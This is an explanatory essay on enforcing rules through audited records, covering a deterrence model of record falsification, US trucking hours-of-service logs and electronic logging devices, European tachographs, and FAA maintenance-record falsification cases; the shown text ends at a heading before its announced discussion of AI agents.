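# Enforcing rules through audited records in trucking, aviation and self-driving cars, and what it implies for AI agents

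## What it means to enforce a rule through records

In record-based enforcement, an authority requires people or companies to record their own conduct, then penalises them for what the records show or for records that are false or missing. Regulators use it where they cannot watch the conduct itself. A police officer at the roadside can see a truck speeding and penalise the driver, and this direct observation and punishment of conduct is called behaviour policing. But to catch a driver who has been awake for 20 hours, which may be the greater danger, the officer needs a record of when the driver started work.

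US truck drivers keep logs of their hours for this reason. Aircraft mechanics sign for the work they do, and companies that test self-driving cars have had to report how the cars behaved. Lawmakers are now introducing logging requirements for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases.

### Why regulators turn to records

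Regulators rely on records partly because they have too few inspectors. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examined American rules on food safety, chemical accidents and pollution. The federal standard for handling dangerous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect a fish processor only once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line the agency had picked was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead.

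More inspectors would not solve the problem when the conduct leaves no visible sign. Meat inspectors long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which does not reveal bacteria. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that an officer beside a road may notice drivers who litter, speed or run red lights, so a single patrol helps to enforce several rules. That patrol does almost nothing to enforce a rule about rest, because fatigue is not visible either. People also behave differently when they are observed. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm may clean its work surfaces only while the inspector is in the building, so enforcing such a rule by observation requires an inspector to be there almost continuously.

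Records also let investigators reconstruct accidents. After a crash, they want to know what the driver did over the previous day or what a mechanic did to a part months earlier, which they can no longer observe. This use is more demanding than punishment because a regulator can deter violations by checking a sample of records, while an investigator needs the record of a particular day that nobody can identify in advance.

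### Source records, derived reports and independent traces

A source record is data captured when the event happens, such as a truck's engine data, a video, or a list of the commands an AI agent ran. A derived report is a summary that the regulated company writes from its source records and sends to the regulator. An independent trace is evidence of the same event held by someone else, such as a fuel receipt, a toll record, or another company's server log.

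Suppose a driver's log shows eight hours of rest in Ohio from 10 p.m., and the trucking company counts that night as legal rest in its monthly summary. A filling station in Indiana has a receipt for diesel the driver bought at 2 a.m. An inspector who compares the summary with the log learns nothing about where the truck was, because the company compiled the summary from the log. The receipt shows that the log is false, because it places the driver in Indiana during the logged rest.

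Accountants call the path from source documents to finished accounts an audit trail. Michael Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, divides it into two steps. People first produce "primary traces" of their work, in daybooks, questionnaires or checklists, and the organisation then aggregates those traces into accounts of its performance. An auditor can follow the trail backwards, from a line in the accounts to the document behind it. This exposes accounts that misstate their sources, but it doesn't show whether a source document was false when it was written.

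Power argues that even an honest trace redescribes an action in categories that somebody chose for a purpose. A truck driver's log has categories for driving, other on-duty work, off-duty time and time in the sleeper berth, but none for lying in the berth for eight hours without sleeping.

### When falsifying a record pays

Economists usually analyse enforcement by comparing what a violation is worth with what it can be expected to cost. The modern literature begins with Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. In the simplest version that Polinsky and Shavell set out, a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Let *g* be what the violation is worth, *q* the chance that an officer sees it and *F* the penalty. Observation then deters the violation when

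*g* < *qF*.

A record gives the violator a choice. One course is to commit the violation and record it honestly. If *a* is the chance that someone audits the record, this costs *aF* on average. The other course is to commit the violation and falsify the record. That costs *c*, the trouble and expense of falsifying, plus *dP*, where *d* is the chance that someone catches the falsification and *P* is the penalty for it. The violator will take whichever course is cheaper, so the rule deters only when the gain is smaller than both costs:

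*g* < min(*aF*, *c* + *dP*).

In this illustrative example, a driver can earn an extra $300 by driving past the legal limit. The chance that an officer notices is 0.01, and the penalty for the violation is $5,000. Auditors check half of all records. Falsifying a record costs the driver $20, and the penalty for falsifying is $10,000.

| Situation | Expected cost of violating | Does the $300 violation pay? |
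|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 | Yes |
| Records that are always honest | 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500 | No |
| Falsification possible, *d* = 0.02 | $20 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $220 | Yes |
| Falsification possible, *d* = 0.05 | $20 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $520 | No |

Enforcement through honest records would be fifty times as strong as enforcement through observation. The possibility of lying removes most of that gain, and a small change in the chance of exposure, *d*, decides whether the violation is profitable. The violation breaks even when *d* is 0.028.

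If audits are the only way to discover false records, *d* is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises the falsehood. With half of all records audited, a *d* of 0.02 means that an auditor spots a false log one time in 25. Auditing every log would double *d* to 0.04, which is enough here to deter the driver. Giving auditors fuel receipts to compare with the logs could raise *d* by as much or more without adding audits. Independent traces also raise *c*, since a driver who must make the log agree with the receipts has more to forge.

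In the example with *d* at 0.02, raising *F* above $440 adds no deterrence, because lying is then cheaper for the driver than honesty. Doubling *F* from $5,000 to $10,000 raises the deterrent effect of observation from $50 to $100, but a driver who falsifies still faces an expected cost of $220. This undercuts a well-known argument, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Becker, that a state can save money by raising fines and employing fewer police, since deterrence by observation depends only on the product of the fine and the chance of detection. They acknowledge in a footnote that high sanctions may lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection, a caveat that becomes central when offenders write the evidence themselves.

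Raising the penalty for falsification helps, up to a point. With *d* at 0.02, *P* would have to exceed $14,000 to deter the $300 violation. But offenders cannot pay more than they have, and a driver may not have $14,000. Polinsky and Shavell propose charging the employer for at least the part of the fine the employee cannot pay, which gives the employer a reason to control the employee.

They also show that a regulator can get offenders to report their own violations with little loss of deterrence. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, an offender expects to pay $100. If the regulator offers a $99 fine to anyone who confesses, offenders will confess and deterrence will hardly change. A truthful log entry that shows a violation is such a confession. In the trucking example, cutting *F* from $5,000 to $430 would lower the expected cost of an honest entry to $215, just below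 the $220 that falsifying costs. The driver with $300 at stake would still break the rule, but the log would show it, and an investigator could trust the log after a crash. However, the regulator could not deter larger violations through audits until it became better at catching lies and raised *F* again.

The model is crude because it assumes that people know the odds and care only about the average cost, and it counts reluctance to lie as another expense in *c*. It also leaves out the chance that an officer catches the violation on the road, though adding that $50 to the $220 would still leave the $300 violation profitable.

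### Five ways a record can fail

Falsification for gain is only part of what can go wrong. A record can fail to support enforcement in five ways:

1. Nobody captures the event. A driver may leave hours out of the log, which is an omission, or write "off duty" while driving, which is falsification from the first entry. A recorder that loses power produces the same gap without anyone lying.
2. The record ties the event to the wrong party. Attribution, meaning the link between a recorded action and whoever performed it, breaks down when one mechanic signs for another's work or when several AI agents act through one account.
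3. Someone alters the record later. A tamper-evident log allows an inspector to detect such changes, though it does not prevent them, and it will faithfully preserve an entry that was false when its maker wrote it.
4. The company defines or selects the event away in its derived report. Definitional gaming is the practice of improving a reported figure by choosing what counts as a reportable event, without stating anything false.
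5. The record is true but says little about harm. A log can establish that a driver was off duty for ten hours and leave open whether the driver slept. The worst form of this is displacement, in which the recorded violation becomes rarer while harmful conduct outside the record becomes more common. It would happen if drivers kept to their legal hours and drove faster to make up the time.

These call for different remedies. Better detection and heavier penalties for lying work against false entries, forged signatures and later alterations. They do not stop definitional gaming, because a company that has stated nothing false can't be penalized for falsification, however large *P* is. To stop that, the regulator has to rewrite the definition or ask for the source records. And if the record is true but uninformative, people can still get hurt even when every part of the deterrence model works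 as intended.

### Two theories of auditing

That last possibility is close to the main point of the best-known criticism of auditing, Power's *The Audit Society* (1997). Power described how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined the traditional audit of financial accounts. He traced the growth to political demands, and argued that audits change what they examine. An organisation that expects an audit builds control systems and reporting structures that an auditor can check, and its members come to organise their work around them. Power's later article lists the damage that critics have documented, including organisations that focus on procedures instead of their purpose, and staff who game the measures.

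In the 2019 article, Power argues that auditing can help as well as harm, because record-keeping can give an organisation a practical way to manage something it values. Power gives the example of the cost of patient care, which health economists promoted as an idea but hospitals could not act on until accountants had a way to record it. Hours of rest are similar, because a haulage company cannot manage its drivers' fatigue if it does not know when they last stopped.

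There is also reason to be cautious about how widely the original criticism applies. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics had found in the book: it concentrated on the United Kingdom, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and it did not explain the mechanism that keeps audit practices going. The 2019 model of the audit trail responded to the third. The second, choosing cases because they already show the effect in question, matters most for judging record-based enforcement. Such cases can establish that auditing sometimes distorts work, but not how often it does.

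Coglianese and Lazer ask when it makes sense for a regulator to depend on a firm's own management. A regulator can set a limit on the harmful output, prescribe the technology or behaviour, or require the firm to analyse its own hazards and plan against them. They call the third approach management-based regulation and argue that it suits problems where harm is expensive to measure and firms differ too much for one prescribed method. Food safety rules of the 1990s, for example, required each processor to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits for those points, monitor them and keep records of the results.

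A limit on driving hours is a simpler kind of rule because it prescribes the behaviour directly, but it is also hard to check. Coglianese and Lazer name worker fatigue among the problems for which governments often have no clear measure of performance short of the disaster they want to prevent. Their account of the consequences fits trucking well. An inspector who visits once a year must rely on the firm's records for everything else, and the firm has a motive to falsify them. Less conspicuously, it can leave out any hazard that an inspector is unlikely to notice. The firm is best able to hide its risks because it understands them best.

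The safeguards they mention are punishment for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the data. In the deterrence model, the first raises *P* and the other two raise *d*. They are warier of private auditors whom the firm selects and pays, because these auditors have some incentive to please their clients and the regulator then has to check the auditor as well as the firm.

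The evidence on results is mixed. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations of the new food safety rules in 44, mostly because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Over roughly the same period, *Salmonella* became less common in the meat the department sampled, by about 10 to 60% depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the rules caused the improvement. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, is less favorable about the approach in environmental policy, judging its benefits unlikely to be large or reliable enough for it to be the mainstay. Still, the meat figures suggest that neither good nor bad paperwork is a reliable guide to safety. The meat was getting cleaner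 even though the plants' plans were poor, and the department could know this only because it had tested the meat itself.

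## Paper logbooks in trucking, 1937 to 2012

Accident investigators have no chemical test for fatigue like those for alcohol and drugs, according to a letter from the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. They infer it from the time of the crash, from witnesses and from how long the driver had worked and slept. *Hours of Service of Drivers; Driver Rest and Sleep for Safe Operations* (2000), a proposal by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, includes the letter. Without a chemical test, regulators try to prevent crashes by limiting drivers' hours, and for decades they relied mostly on the drivers to write those hours down.

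### The limits on hours

Congress ordered limits on drivers' hours in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the regulator of interstate trucking, issued them in December 1937. The commission reasoned that a safe driver needs the chance to sleep about eight hours, and that someone who works 16 hours a day does not have that chance after meals, dressing and the journey home. The first rules allowed drivers up to 15 hours on duty in any 24, of which 12 could be work, and 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight. Unions wanted an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week. In July 1938 the commission replaced the 12-hour limit on work with a 10-hour limit on driving and required eight consecutive hours off duty. It admitted that it had no statistics showing how long a person could safely drive.

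In 1962 the commission dropped the 24-hour cycle and, according to FMCSA, never clearly explained why. A driver could now legally start at midnight, drive until 10 a.m., take eight hours off and drive again from 6 p.m. to midnight. That made 16 hours of driving in one day, and an accurate log would have shown no violation.

FMCSA rewrote the limits in 2003. Today a driver may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window and must then take 10 hours off. The weekly limits are still 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight, though 34 consecutive hours off now restart the count. The 14-hour window keeps running while the truck is stopped. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes a couple, Lisa and Lee Schmitt, who came on duty at 9 a.m. to collect a load of eggs in Minnesota and waited five hours for a trailer repair and loading.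 They had to stop driving by 11 p.m., so they could use only nine of their 11 driving hours.

### How an officer checks a log

The commission wanted drivers to carry a record that would let a patrol officer see at once whether they were over the limit. It also wanted its own staff to be able to use the record to check the trucking companies. *Hours of Service of Drivers; Supporting Documents* (1998), a proposal by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversaw trucking before FMCSA, quotes the commission on both purposes.

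The log's official name is the record of duty status (RODS). Each day has a grid with the 24 hours running across it and four rows for the driver's status: off duty, sleeper berth, driving, and on duty but not driving. The last row covers jobs such as refuelling or waiting at a loading dock. The driver draws a line along the row for the current status, moves to another row when the status changes, and notes the place of each change. Drivers keep copies for seven days, and the company keeps the logs for six months.

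An officer starts with the grid, adding up the driving row since the last full rest to check the 11-hour limit, counting from the moment the driver came on duty to check the 14-hour window, and totaling the past week's on-duty hours to check the weekly limit. Next, the officer compares the hours with the map, since a driver who logs six hours between towns 500 miles apart has probably left some driving out. Then the officer turns to the papers in the cab. Levinson (2023), in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, draws on the sociologist Karen Levy's book about surveillance in trucking to describe how the driver used to pass the logbook out of the window, and the officer could read it, ask questions, consult databases and check truck-stop receipts.

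The regulations call such papers supporting documents, and FHWA lists more than 30 kinds, including fuel and toll receipts, bills of lading (the contracts that describe a shipment), weighing tickets and phone bills. They are useful because people make them for other purposes, but some are more independent than others. A shipper keeps its own gate records, but a dispatch record belongs to the company that may have told the driver to hurry, and a driver can throw away a fuel receipt.

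Suppose a driver picks up a load in Chicago at noon on Monday and must deliver it to Dallas, about 950 miles away, by 7 a.m. on Tuesday. At 60 miles an hour, the drive takes nearly 16 hours. Under the present limits, the driver would have to stop near Tulsa late on Monday, rest for 10 hours and arrive at about 2 p.m., seven hours late. Instead, the driver goes straight through, stopping only for half an hour to refuel in St. Louis, and falsely logs the departure as 2 a.m. on Monday to make room for a rest.

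| Time | Where the truck is | What the driver logs |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | Parked in Chicago | Leaving Chicago |
| Monday, noon | Leaving Chicago | Driving, 570 miles from Chicago |
| Monday, 1:30 p.m. | In Illinois | Stopping near Tulsa to sleep |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | Refuelling in St. Louis | Asleep near Tulsa |
| Monday, midnight | Passing Tulsa | Passing Tulsa, after 10 hours' rest |
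| Tuesday, 4:20 a.m. | Arriving in Dallas | Arriving in Dallas |

An officer who stops the truck south of Tulsa at 2 a.m. sees a log with legal hours and a plausible speed. A midnight toll receipt from Tulsa is consistent with both the false log and the actual trip. The 5 p.m. fuel receipt from St. Louis contradicts the log, which shows the driver asleep about 360 miles away at that time.

The false log would also have failed if an officer had stopped the truck in Missouri at 8 p.m., when the log showed it parked near Tulsa. A second logbook solves both problems. The driver fills in the first book truthfully from noon, so an officer in Missouri sees an honest log and a matching receipt. At 11:30 p.m., after using up the 11 hours, the driver hides that book and the St. Louis receipt and brings out the second book, which holds the false entries. An officer who stops the truck after that sees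 a log that looks legal and papers that agree with it.

Exposing the second book requires a record that the driver doesn't control, such as the fuel supplier's billing statement or the shipper's gate record. An auditor is more likely to find these at the company's office than in the cab. Since 1983 federal rules have required companies to keep supporting documents with the logs for six months, but at first the rules did not define which documents counted. FHWA explains that it had meant only the documents that a company actually used to check its drivers. Under that definition, a company that did not check its drivers had no supporting documents to keep. The agency's 1993 guidance extended the duty to documents that a company *could* use, and in 1994 Congress told the agency to specify how many documents companies must keep and which kinds.

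That took two decades. Companies objected to the burden of keeping the documents, and FMCSA withdrew one proposal in 2007 after discovering that it had badly underestimated the paperwork. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, eventually obtained a court order forcing the agency to act. FMCSA (2015) set the limit at eight documents for each day on duty, and also required drivers still using paper to keep their toll receipts.

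A mismatch between two documents does not always mean that one is false. FMCSA gives the example of a driver who punches a time card at 8 a.m. and logs off-duty time until 11, when the load is ready. At the time, labor law and trucking regulations defined working time differently, so both records could be accurate. An officer who did not know this might cite the driver for a false log.

### Why drivers lied, and how often

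Truckers called logbooks "comic books" because so much of what was in them was fiction. Drivers falsified them mainly for money. Companies pay most long-distance drivers by the mile, and Levinson notes that waiting time at a customer's dock is often unpaid even though it can use up legal working hours. The rules before 2003 also gave drivers a reason to log that wait as "off duty". Off-duty breaks did not count towards the 15 hours after which a driver had to stop driving, so misreporting a three-hour wait let a driver continue three hours later into the night. Federal law also exempts interstate truck drivers from the general right to overtime pay after 40 hours a week, which makes long hours cheaper for employers.

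Customers add to the pressure. If the Schmitts had missed their 9 a.m. delivery slot, they might have waited hours to unload and lost later jobs. Lee Schmitt, who began driving three decades earlier, told FreightWaves that drivers drove for as long as it took to deliver the load. He admitted exceeding the legal hours, but said that 99% of people would go to bed when they were tired. Employers also benefited from the extra miles. At FMCSA's public hearings in 2012, drivers complained mainly about companies that pushed them to break the hours rules.

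Most of the figures on falsification come from interviews in the 1990s. FMCSA cites three studies:

- Braver and colleagues (1992) interviewed more than 1,200 drivers at truck stops and inspection stations, and classified 73% as violators of the hours rules.
- McCartt and colleagues (1997) surveyed long-distance drivers in New York State in 1995. Over a third said they drove for more than 60 hours in a typical week.
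- Belzer and colleagues (1999) surveyed over 800 drivers at Midwestern truck stops in 1997. In the previous 30 days, 56% had worked more hours than they recorded. Only 16% thought logbooks were generally accurate.

The third study is the most direct evidence of false entries, since the first two measured only long hours. In this 1998 survey by the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire, reported by Automotive Fleet, 54% of truckers broke the hours rule more than once a month. Although 45% claimed to follow the rule, only 16% believed that other drivers kept truthful logs. Either drivers underestimated how honest their colleagues were, or some of the 45% were not telling the truth.

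FMCSA also compared the mileage drivers reported with what the hours limit allowed. For a driver who takes two weeks of holiday and works the other 351 days of the year, the limit of 70 hours in eight days allows 351 ÷ 8 × 70, or about 3,071 hours on duty. Driving for all of those hours at an average of 50 miles an hour, the driver would cover 153,562 miles. Yet a tenth of the long-haul drivers in the 1997 survey reported 170,000 miles or more. To do that legally, they would have needed to average more than 55 miles an hour all year without ever stopping to load or refuel. The agency concluded that these drivers had grossly violated the limits, overestimated their mileage or counted miles that a partner drove while they slept.

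None of this gives a reliable national rate, because truck stops attract long-distance drivers, and in the 1997 survey local drivers were the least likely to under-record their hours. Still, in all the surveys, false logs were common enough for drivers to assume that most of their colleagues kept them. The chance of exposure, *d* in the deterrence model, must therefore have been low.

### The European tachograph

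The European Economic Community turned to a machine much earlier, adopting a rule in 1970 that required tachographs in many trucks and buses. A tachograph uses a signal from the vehicle's transmission to record speed, distance and driving time. The older type scratched these onto a paper disc that turned once a day, so an officer could see when the vehicle had moved and how fast. Since 2006 most new vehicles covered by the rules have needed a digital version, which stores the data in the unit and on a personal card that the driver inserts. By 2014 one manufacturer had more than 5 million electronic tachographs and similar devices in use worldwide, according to FMCSA (2014).

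Drivers and workshops found ways to cheat with both types of tachograph. With units that used discs, they bent the recording arm, swapped discs during a shift or put another driver's name on a disc. With digital units, some drivers used a colleague's card, so the driving time was accurate but recorded under the wrong person. Others used magnets or added electronics to interfere with the motion sensor, so that the unit recorded rest while the truck was moving. Tachographs introduced in 2019 also use satellite positioning, so they can detect when the sensor's signal conflicts with the truck's movement.

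In both Europe and the United States, automatic recorders can detect when a truck is moving, but the driver still has to report whether parked time was work or rest. FMCSA acknowledged in 2014 that no technology could make that distinction automatically, so it continued to require supporting documents for work other than driving.

### From voluntary recorders to a mandate

American companies could use automatic recorders in place of paper from 1985 under a waiver program, and from 1988 under a general rule. In 2000 FMCSA proposed requiring them for long-haul and regional drivers. It dropped the proposal in 2003, saying it could not estimate the costs and benefits and needed more time to consider privacy. In 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington criticised the agency for failing to test devices that companies had been using for over 15 years.

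FMCSA then tried a narrower rule aimed at companies with poor compliance. Its 2007 proposal would have required recorders if two reviews within two years each found violations of the hours rules in more than 10% of the records examined. Many commenters objected that this would catch too few companies. The final rule, issued in April 2010, would have required a company to fit recorders to its whole fleet for two years after only one such review. FMCSA justified the stricter test by noting that companies over the 10% threshold had a crash rate 40% above the general level.

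Under this design, a company had to give up paper logs only after reviewers found violations in them, so a company whose drivers falsified carefully had a better chance of keeping paper than one whose drivers recorded their violations honestly. The rule could also burden innocent drivers. If 11 of a company's 100 drivers broke the rules, the other 89 would get recorders too.

The rule never took full effect. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and three drivers challenged it, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in August 2011. Judge Wood (2011), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, held that FMCSA had ignored a requirement in a 1988 statute. Any rule on monitoring devices had to ensure that nobody used them to harass drivers, although companies could use them to monitor productivity.

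The rule that the association overturned had applied only to the worst companies. FMCSA had already proposed a much broader requirement in February 2011, while the case was pending. In July 2012, within a year of the ruling, Congress passed the Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21). It ordered the agency to require electronic logging devices (ELDs) for interstate drivers who had to keep logs, which covered nearly the whole long-distance industry. ELDs connect to the engine and record driving time automatically. The statute also repeated the ban on harassment.

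### The objection from harassment and privacy

Drivers feared that recorders would give their employers more power over them. When a driver keeps a paper log, the dispatcher has to phone to ask how the trip is going. With a recorder that transmits in real time, the dispatcher can see that the truck has stopped and that the driver has two legal hours left, even if the driver is too tired to use them. Commenters told FMCSA that companies with such devices were already pressing tired drivers to continue. On this view, a device meant to reduce fatigue could increase it, because companies would expect drivers to work the legal maximum.

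In the 2010 rule, FMCSA responded with a single sentence saying that it had taken the statutory requirement into account. Wood found this plainly inadequate. She said the agency should have explained where monitoring productivity ends and harassment begins, how much harassment already occurred and what would prevent more of it. It could have compared companies that used the devices with companies that did not. FMCSA's lawyers argued that its privacy assessment covered the issue, but the court replied that privacy and harassment are different. The court did not decide whether the devices led to harassment or whether, as the drivers claimed, mandatory recorders violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

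The privacy objection is that drivers eat and sleep in long-haul trucks, so a device that tracks the truck also tracks their private lives. Drivers also worried about what else companies and officials might do with the data. In 2000 FMCSA had answered that a recorder was only a more effective form of the self-reporting that drivers had done on paper for decades, and that its proposal did not authorise audio or video recording. This answer is incomplete, because drivers decide what to write on paper but not what an engine sensor records, which is also why the sensor is better evidence.

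FMCSA gave a fuller answer after 2011. It proposed recording a moving truck's location only once an hour and at events such as a change of duty status, and not precisely enough to identify a street address. Drivers would have access to their own records and would have to approve any change the company made. The agency also argued that a tamper-resistant record could protect drivers, since a company that forced someone to break the limits would leave evidence.

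The 2015 final rule prohibited harassment, added a civil penalty to the one for the underlying violation, and gave drivers a way to complain. It required a mute function on devices that carry messages, so that dispatchers could not wake a driver in the sleeper berth, and it preserved the original entries when anyone edited a log. But FMCSA defined harassment narrowly. The company must have used information from the device, or from technology inseparable from it, in an action that it knew or should have known would make the driver exceed the hours limits or drive while ill or tired. The definition does not cover pressuring an alert driver to use every remaining legal minute.

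The drivers' association sued again, and this time it lost. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Denies Challenge to FMCSA Electronic Logging Device Rule* (2016) reports that the court found the rule's protections against harassment and its treatment of confidentiality adequate. Companies could still collect more data than the rule required. Levinson reports Levy's finding that they could add software to follow a truck minute by minute and reprimand the driver for braking too hard. Levy also observed that a dispatcher watching the weather on television might overrule a driver who thought the road ahead was too dangerous.

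## Signed maintenance records in aviation, up to 2018

Aircraft maintenance is harder to check afterwards than a truck driver's log, which an officer can compare with fuel receipts that show where the truck was. Much of the work happens inside engines or behind panels that mechanics then close. Nobody can tell from the outside how many hours an engine has run since its last overhaul, or whether someone greased a screw in the tail. Deciding whether an aircraft is airworthy, meaning that it conforms to its approved design and is safe to fly, therefore depends largely on reading its paperwork.

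A single wrong maintenance entry can mislead readers for years. According to the NTSB's *Billy Nolen v. Forest M. Kirst* (2022), Forest Kirst, a pilot and mechanic, bought a used engine in 2011 that had run about 1,166 hours since its last overhaul. To count as an overhaul, the work must include disassembly, cleaning, inspection, any necessary repairs, reassembly and a test run. The seller had signed for everything except repairs and the test run. Kirst installed the engine, recorded a test run and reset the time since overhaul to zero. Later that month he logged 12.1 hours since overhaul, when the true figure was about 1,178.

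Another mechanic, Frederick Distad, signed for the plane's annual inspection in 2012 and relied on the log's entry for the overhaul. He testified that mechanics rely on each other's records, and that an inspector does not tear down a part to check certified work unless something looks wrong. The false figure went unchallenged until Kirst had an accident in 2014 and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, examined the log.

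### What a mechanic signs

Under the federal rule on maintenance entries, 14 CFR 43.9, whoever works on an aircraft must describe the work or cite an accepted document that describes it, and must record the date of completion. The person who approves the work adds a signature and the number and type of their certificate, the FAA's term for a mechanic's license. That signature approves the aircraft's return to service, but only for the work described. For inspections, 14 CFR 43.11 also requires the aircraft's total flying time and a statement either that it is airworthy or that it has listed defects.

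A certified mechanic can approve most minor repairs. Major repairs and annual inspections generally need a mechanic who also holds an inspection authorization, or an approved repair station. Part 121 sets separate rules for airlines. Before a plane flies again after maintenance, an authorized person must sign a release certifying that the work followed the airline's manual and that no known condition makes the plane unairworthy. For the most critical jobs, someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it.

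Under 14 CFR 91.417, the operator, not the mechanic, must keep the maintenance records. It must keep the entry for a routine job until the work is repeated or superseded, or for one year. It must also keep an up-to-date record of items such as total flying time, the remaining life of parts with a fixed limit, and compliance with airworthiness directives, which are the FAA's orders to correct a known hazard. That record goes to the buyer when the aircraft is sold. The airline rule is similar, but an airline must keep the records of the last complete overhaul until another of equivalent scope replaces it.

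FAA inspectors sample these records, typically by looking for a signed entry for each item on a list of work the aircraft needed. The FAA's *In the Matter of American Air Network, Inc* (2008) describes one such check. In January 2002 an anonymous caller told an inspector that a corporate jet near Los Angeles was overdue for maintenance. The company managing the jet tracked maintenance by computer and could print a list of when each job was last done and next due. This list did not qualify as a maintenance record because it lacked signatures, descriptions of the work and approvals for return to service.

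The inspectors checked the logbooks and the tags from replaced parts instead. One directive required a yearly inspection of the battery cables unless someone had rewired them, and the last signed entry was from August 1995. The company said mechanics had done some of the undocumented work but that it could not find the records. The FAA upheld all 18 counts against the company and a $49,000 penalty. The operator had to be able to show that the work had been done, so nobody had to prove that an entry was false.

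### When a wrong entry becomes a false one

The FAA's *14 CFR 43.12* (2016) prohibits anyone from making, or causing someone else to make, a fraudulent or intentionally false entry in a required record. The FAA has to prove three things:

1. The entry was false.
2. The falsehood was material, which means that it could influence a decision, such as an inspector's.
3. The person knew that the entry was false.

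*Preventing Falsification of Maintenance Records* (Filler, 1993), an article by an aviation lawyer, explains that the same faulty repair can bring different penalties depending on what the mechanic writes in the record. A mechanic who repairs a part without following the manual has made an improper repair, and the usual penalty is a temporary suspension. If the mechanic also writes that the repair followed a particular section of the manual, knowing that it did not, the entry is an intentional falsification and will probably lead to revocation.

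The hardest element to prove is that the signer knew the record was false. It would be easier in Filler's example, where a mechanic signs that tire pressures are within limits and an auditor finds them far off an hour later. The signature alone doesn't show what the mechanic knew, but the auditor's reading makes it hard to believe that anyone checked the tires.

Omissions are harder still to punish as falsification. Shackelford, a law firm, describes an earlier case in which a judge held that failing to make an entry could not breach the falsification rule, because the rule covers only entries that someone has made. A mechanic who writes nothing may break the rule that requires an entry, but that is a lesser charge. The ruling left open how to treat an entry that describes only part of a job.

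### The 2018 decision on omissions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, also hears appeals against the FAA's penalties. In May 2018 it took up the case of AeroBearings, a Texas repair station that worked on the bearings inside jet engines. The company had taken worn bearings apart, polished away the damage and put them back together. On the release forms it wrote "overhauled" and cited the inspection section of the manufacturer's manual, but did not mention the disassembly or polishing. Other sections of the manual prohibited disassembly.

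The FAA's inspector admitted that the words on the forms were not false when read alone. An administrative law judge therefore rejected the falsification charge. The NTSB reversed that decision, finding that the company had left a misleading impression by choosing what to include.

To establish that a repair shop knew its records were false, the NTSB extended a doctrine called willful disregard, which it had previously applied to pilots who signed medical forms without reading the questions. One pilot had testified that he "just glanced over" a question. Under the doctrine, someone who chose not to find out whether his answer was false cannot use his ignorance as a defense. The NTSB held that the shop had shown the same disregard for the truth by selecting what to record, whether it wanted to save time or to deceive.

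John Goglia, a mechanic and former NTSB member, objected in AIN's *Your Certificate May Be On the Line for What You Don’t Record* that this would catch ordinary shortcuts. A mechanic looking for the cause of a stiff flight control might disconnect the left side, find nothing wrong and reassemble it, then replace a bad bearing on the right. Many mechanics would record only the new bearing, and Goglia had done so himself without meaning to deceive anyone. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, dissented for a similar reason. The stricter view still has merit, because reassembling the left side could introduce a fault, and without a record the next mechanic would have no reason to look there.

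The extension lasted 14 months, until the D.C. Circuit threw out the falsification finding and the revocation that rested on it in *Kornitzky Group, LLC v. Daniel K. Elwell* (July 2019). The court agreed that the incomplete entries were materially false, because they hid work that a customer needed to know about. But the NTSB's own precedents required proof that the owner, Zev Galel, understood what the form asked for. Galel had testified that the form's box, labeled only "Remarks", did not need a full list of the work, and the company had passed earlier FAA inspections with forms filled in that way.

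An incomplete entry can count as a false one, but a mechanic who honestly misunderstood the form has a defense. The FAA can partly address this by stating clearly on the form what to disclose, which makes a claim of misunderstanding harder to believe. The agency proposed changes to its falsification rules in 2024.

### Revocation and prosecution

The FAA's standard response to a falsified record is to revoke every certificate the person holds. Greg Reigel, an aviation lawyer, explains in D.O.M. Magazine's *Beyond FAA Enforcement* that a mechanic who also flies loses the pilot's certificate too, must wait at least a year to reapply, and then has to retake the tests. Filler adds that the FAA usually issues an emergency order, so the revocation takes effect before any hearing.

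The official reason for revoking a certificate over falsification is that it shows a lack of the care, judgment and responsibility that a certificate holder needs. Suspension suits someone who has made a bad repair and can learn to do better, but it is less useful for a mechanic whose signature other people can no longer trust. Because revocation is the harsher penalty, mechanics also have a reason to record a bad repair honestly, in line with the deterrence model, but only if they think a lie might be discovered.

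For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that someone lied knowingly. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-121* (1987) revised the offense of falsifying airline records, which also covers intentionally failing to keep them. By 1993 the maximum prison term was five years. Prosecutors can add general charges such as false statements to the government, conspiracy, mail fraud and obstruction of justice. In Reigel's examples from around 2011, sentences range from probation to 30 days in jail, and he notes that prosecution is not the norm.

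### Eastern Air Lines, 1990

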